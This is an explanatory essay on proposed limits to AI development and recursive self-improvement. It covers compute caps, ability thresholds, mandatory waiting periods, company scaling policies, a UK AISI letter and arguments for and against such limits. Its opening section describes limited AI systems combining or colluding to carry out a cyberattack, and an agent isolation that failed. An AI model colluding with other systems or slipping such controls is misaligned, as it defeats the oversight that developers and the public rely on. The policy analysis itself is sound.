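Combining limited systems doesn't always restore the abilities they lack individually. Two models that lack the same piece of knowledge can't supply it to each other, although they might discover it if they could run experiments. Abilities made of separate steps are easier to restore. If one system can plan, another can write code and a third can run it, the three together may be able to carry out a cyberattack that none could alone.

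Drexler thought designers could prevent systems from colluding by making them different, giving them different information and tasks, and restricting their communication. That would help, because systems with no shared training or purpose have less reason to work together and fewer ways to do it. But the restrictions have to work, and OpenAI's attempt to isolate its agents before the Hugging Face incident failed.

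Developers who rely on capacity limits have to test the whole system, including its tools, shared storage and copies of the model, and repeat the tests whenever someone adds a connection. This is much harder than testing a single model, particularly when customers can connect the model to whatever they like.

### Useful enough to matter?

A limited AI might do its job safely without affecting the danger from unlimited ones. *Relevant limited AI* gives the example of a "Provability Oracle", which would only determine whether mathematical statements can be proved. Such a system might be very safe and help mathematicians greatly. But people couldn't agree to build only this kind of AI forever, and it has no obvious use that would stop somebody from building a more dangerous one. The page therefore poses the open problem of finding a task that a limited AI could do and that would greatly improve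 humanity's prospects.

*Superintelligence 13* similarly says that stunting an AI seems only to delay the danger, since somebody less careful may build one without the limits. But the post also suggests that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared our goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

A limited AI could be useful without solving everything at once if it did several smaller jobs well, such as finding flaws in software before attackers do, checking the work of stronger systems or helping researchers understand what a model has learned. Some of these jobs would require the skills that developers might most want to leave out. An AI that is good enough to secure a power company's computers could probably also attack them, so its developers would have to limit its access instead of its skills.

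## Which limits on AI development are proposed to prevent runaway growth?

People who propose limits on AI development want them to apply to every company that builds the most advanced AI, because one company's limits do not stop a rival from building AI without them. Some of the proposed rules would cap how large or capable a model may become, and others would restrict how companies use AI to build its successors.

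### Caps on compute

Compute is easier to measure than intelligence because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips. Few companies can make these chips, and running so many of them uses enough electricity to be hard to hide.

Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, proposed indefinite limits on the total compute used to train any one neural network and on how fast it may run. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and he suggested that AI might begin to surpass people around that level. He estimated that a system needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person. Any such limit needs a rule for counting operations, because a chip's speed can vary tenfold or more with the precision of the numbers it works on. Aguirre counts operations on 16-bit numbers.

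*Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes capping the computation used by AI systems at 10^27 FLOP for training, about 50 times what GPT-4 took, and 10^20 FLOP per second for running.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, would set the limit far lower. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Under the draft, nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, and training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to be monitored. Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10^23 FLOP, since a company could otherwise improve a strong model with little compute. People could keep using existing AI.

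To make checks possible, countries would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen of those chips running at full speed would need about two years to do 10^24 FLOP, so a small unregistered group couldn't easily break the ban. Inspectors could look for larger clusters by checking sales records and electricity use.

Once inspectors find the chips, they also have to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary use of an existing model, preferably without learning the owner's secrets. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) asks countries to invest in hardware verification technology, which could make a future agreement between the US and China possible.

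### Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

A cap on training compute doesn't fix how much a company can get out of that compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, three years of progress give a company the equivalent of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the original compute. To hold this effective compute steady, regulators would have to cut the cap just as fast:

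| Years since the cap began | Effective compute under a fixed cap (FLOP) | Cap that would hold it steady (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^25 |

By the third year, anyone with twice the compute used to train GPT-4 could match a model that once needed 10^27 FLOP. The higher estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a fixed cap would allow a thousand times the original effective compute after three years.

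Efficiency might grow more slowly under a training cap, because many algorithmic advances help large training runs much more than small ones. But a company could still use its AI to develop better algorithms, so the self-improvement loop would continue. If that made efficiency grow faster, the cap would also weaken faster.

Regulators could lower the cap on a schedule, but they would need to know how fast efficiency was growing, and companies mostly keep that secret. A cap that kept falling would eventually affect universities and small firms. MIRI's draft also restricts research that could lead towards superintelligence, including work on more efficient training. This addresses the efficiency gains at their source, but research is much harder to track than chips, and the restriction would affect people who only want to make small, harmless models cheaper.

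### Stopping at set levels of ability

Another proposal is to limit what a model can do, however little compute it took. In OpenAI's 30 November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

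OpenAI's preferred measure, alongside other tests, is perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the test for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor the models.

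Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company could therefore make its AI considerably more capable without moving closer to the threshold. OpenAI also hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

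*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out a plan that relies on law instead of agreement between companies. Its five principles for legislation include risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that public agencies or licensed third parties would do the mandatory testing. If a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, the law would make it possible to block its training or use.

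An ability threshold accounts for progress from better algorithms, which a compute cap misses. However, regulators can apply a compute cap before training starts, while they can't test a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained.

### Limits on the improvement loop

Brakel's statement also supports a call by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, for countries to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until research has made it safe. Brakel doesn't say how much of the development work AI would have to do before the limit applied. Depending on how broadly the term is defined, the limit could cover every engineer who uses a coding assistant or only something that no company says it is doing yet.

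In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first piece in a series for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. The arrangement matters because the same model poses different risks depending on whether it only suggests experiments to a researcher or also runs them, judges the results and starts the next training run.

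The narrowest proposal is to forbid full automation. In September OpenAI said that fully autonomous self-improvement wasn't happening and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely", as Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’* reports. Such a rule would leave some decisions to people, such as whether to start a training run or let a new model do research. But a company could comply by having one manager approve whatever the AI recommended. To be effective, the rule would have to specify which decisions people must make and what they must understand first.

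#### A speed limit

Amodei also wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would give people time to study each model before companies used it to build the next.

In Ord's terms, the 90-day wait puts a minimum on the generation time, so there could be no more than about four generations a year. That rules out singular growth but not fast growth, as in Solomonoff's example with a quarter-year minimum.

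Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own models. If a generation takes six months, a 14-day wait adds about 8% to it and a 90-day wait adds about half. The actual slowdown would be smaller because the previous model could keep doing research during the wait. A company could also improve the tools and instructions around the old model without starting a new wait. Anthropic's version exempts safety work, but research on understanding and aligning models can also make them more capable.

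### Company thresholds

Both companies already have their own rules about AI that speeds up AI R&D. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can reach a threshold in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that two years' worth of improvement at the old rate arrives in one. This is not the same as doubling each researcher's productivity. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration.

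Anthropic's position changed quickly while it was preparing to sell shares to the public:

- **26 October:** It told investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- **2 November:** It added that it had already missed one in this way, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.
- **10 November:** It said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

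On 9 November, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. That statement is about a single model, so it is compatible with the other, which is about where the company's research is heading. METR had found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but the forecasts behind the company's decision aren't public.

Reaching the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems, and test models more thoroughly for misalignment. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

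At the end of the month, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei describes such actions as voluntary first steps towards the law he wants.

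OpenAI set two levels for self-improvement in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI R&D, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI requires stronger security at the High level, and at the Critical level it would halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

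A threshold set at a fivefold speed-up gives a much later warning than one set at a doubling, but reaching it has a stronger consequence. OpenAI said in September that fully autonomous self-improvement wasn't happening, which suggests it did not think it had reached Critical. The "automated research intern" it announced that month sounds at least close to High. OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

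### The UK institute's letter

On the day Amodei and OpenAI published their essays, the UK government released a letter to the prime minister from the heads of AISI, its AI testing body. They warned that using AI to develop AI could substantially speed up progress as early as 2027. According to Inc. Russia, they had no reliable evidence that existing safety measures would keep more powerful systems under control.

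The letter draws partly on data from the companies. At Anthropic, more than 90% of research work already involves AI substantially. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of agents' work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. A researcher who spent eight hours checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

AISI's leaders therefore think partial automation is dangerous too. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. This also weakens rules that keep people in charge, since people can approve every step without understanding most of them. Governments may be slow to notice, because companies use their strongest models internally for months before releasing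 them, and may never release some.

The letter acknowledges uncertainty about when AI progress will speed up and by how much. It says that shortages of compute or new data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the letter's figures are the companies' own estimates.

AISI plans to publish voluntary draft standards for the industry within weeks, covering how companies monitor advanced models, disclose automated research and manage risks. Prime minister Andy Burnham goes further in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, calling for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency next year to pursue one.

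### Ball's case against broad limits

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but says he speaks only for himself, thinks fear of self-improvement is producing bad policy. His argument in the Hyperdimensional post *Iron Makes Iron* depends on a distinction between weak recursion, in which a technology helps make better versions of itself, and strong recursion, in which it develops its own successor. As far as he knows, strong recursion has never happened. He says even people don't do it, because they pass on knowledge to their children but don't design better brains for them.

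Ball would use the law to prevent companies from handing control of AI development to AI. He also supports embedded evaluators, audits and public reports of dangerous incidents. He objects to banning weak recursion, because most of its risks come with benefits. An AI better at designing chemicals might help someone make a poison, but it might also lead to new materials. The software flaws an AI finds were already there, and hostile states may already know about them.

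He adds that safety work depends on weak recursion. Companies use AI to monitor their agents, secure their computers and study how models work. A limit that removed those tools might slow AI progress but make AI harder to control at each stage.

Ball's objection is a strong argument against a ban on using AI in AI research, but few of the proposals go that far. Amodei's proposed wait would delay a new model's use in AI research but not forbid it, and OpenAI's position rules out only unsafe full automation. The objection applies more strongly to MIRI's restrictions on research and to the broadest reading of Brakel's statement.

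#### What supporters reply

The distinction between weak and strong recursion may be hard to enforce because companies can move gradually from one to the other. For example, the share of Anthropic's AI R&D that Claude leads has risen steeply within months. A law that covered only strong recursion would not apply until humans had stopped making any important decisions in the process. By then it might be too late to act, especially as Anthropic admits it has failed to notice an acceleration while it was happening.

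The long history of using AI to build AI is only partly reassuring. Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, told reporters that attempts to have models improve other models had brought "minor improvements, but not big creative leaps". Aguirre replied that companies are now much closer to such leaps. Recent experience seems to support Aguirre, although the most dramatic figures come from the companies themselves.

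Aguirre also thinks the lost benefits would be modest, because people could get nearly everything they want from AI no more capable than the best systems of 2024 and could pursue the rest later, carefully and by common agreement. This is more plausible for office work than for medicine, where a delay of several years in finding a treatment could lead to many deaths. Both Aguirre and Ball are relying on judgement here rather than measurement.

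### Rivals who keep going

Competition is the most practical objection to slowing down. Amodei himself thinks a complete halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Freedom Bunker reports his estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed each generation of a company's models by the full 90 days, two generations would be enough to erase a six-month lead over a rival that didn't wait.

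Amodei proposes extending America's lead over China by blocking sales of chips and chip-making equipment to the country, cutting off its access to data centres abroad, and protecting models' weights from theft. That would give American companies time to be more careful. But this plan might make it harder to reach the agreement with China that a joint limit would need. Brakel's approach depends on both countries accepting checks on their hardware, which seems unlikely while each fears that the other will use the delay to catch up.

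Companies also compete with each other. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October share filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds at "closing the loop" of self-improvement. The delay announced a month later shows that it will give up some time on its own, but it is doubtful that it would give up much more. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it needs customers to pay for them.

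A law that covered every American company would remove much of this pressure at home. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei would give a regulator great power without explaining who would control it, and that established companies would end up writing the rules. Amodei would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones and keep companies liable for harm even if they complied. These provisions would limit what companies could gain from a weak law, but they don't settle who would supervise the regulator.

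### Which limits bind today?

At the end of November 2026, most of these limits were either voluntary or only proposed:

| Limit | Status |
|---|---|
| Safety duties for large models in the EU and California | Law |
| Caps on training compute | Proposed |
| Ban on fully automated AI R&D | Proposed |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, with powers to block training | Proposed |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, training delay and release pause | Voluntary |
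| Anthropic's and OpenAI's acceleration thresholds | Company policy |
| AISI's standards | Voluntary, drafts due within weeks |

The main American guide to managing AI risks, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is also voluntary. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* points out that such frameworks depend on a person being able to observe the system and step in, which may stop being possible as AI does more of the research. According to Westminster Brief, a British minister told Parliament in May that regulations already apply to AI at the point of use. Such rules govern products once people use them, so they do little to limit research inside a company.

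Laws in the EU and California use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. In the EU, the makers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must generally assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's law starts at 10^26 FLOP and requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, though the companies decide much of their content. Neither law sets a maximum, so a company that meets its duties may train a model of any size and use it to build the next one.
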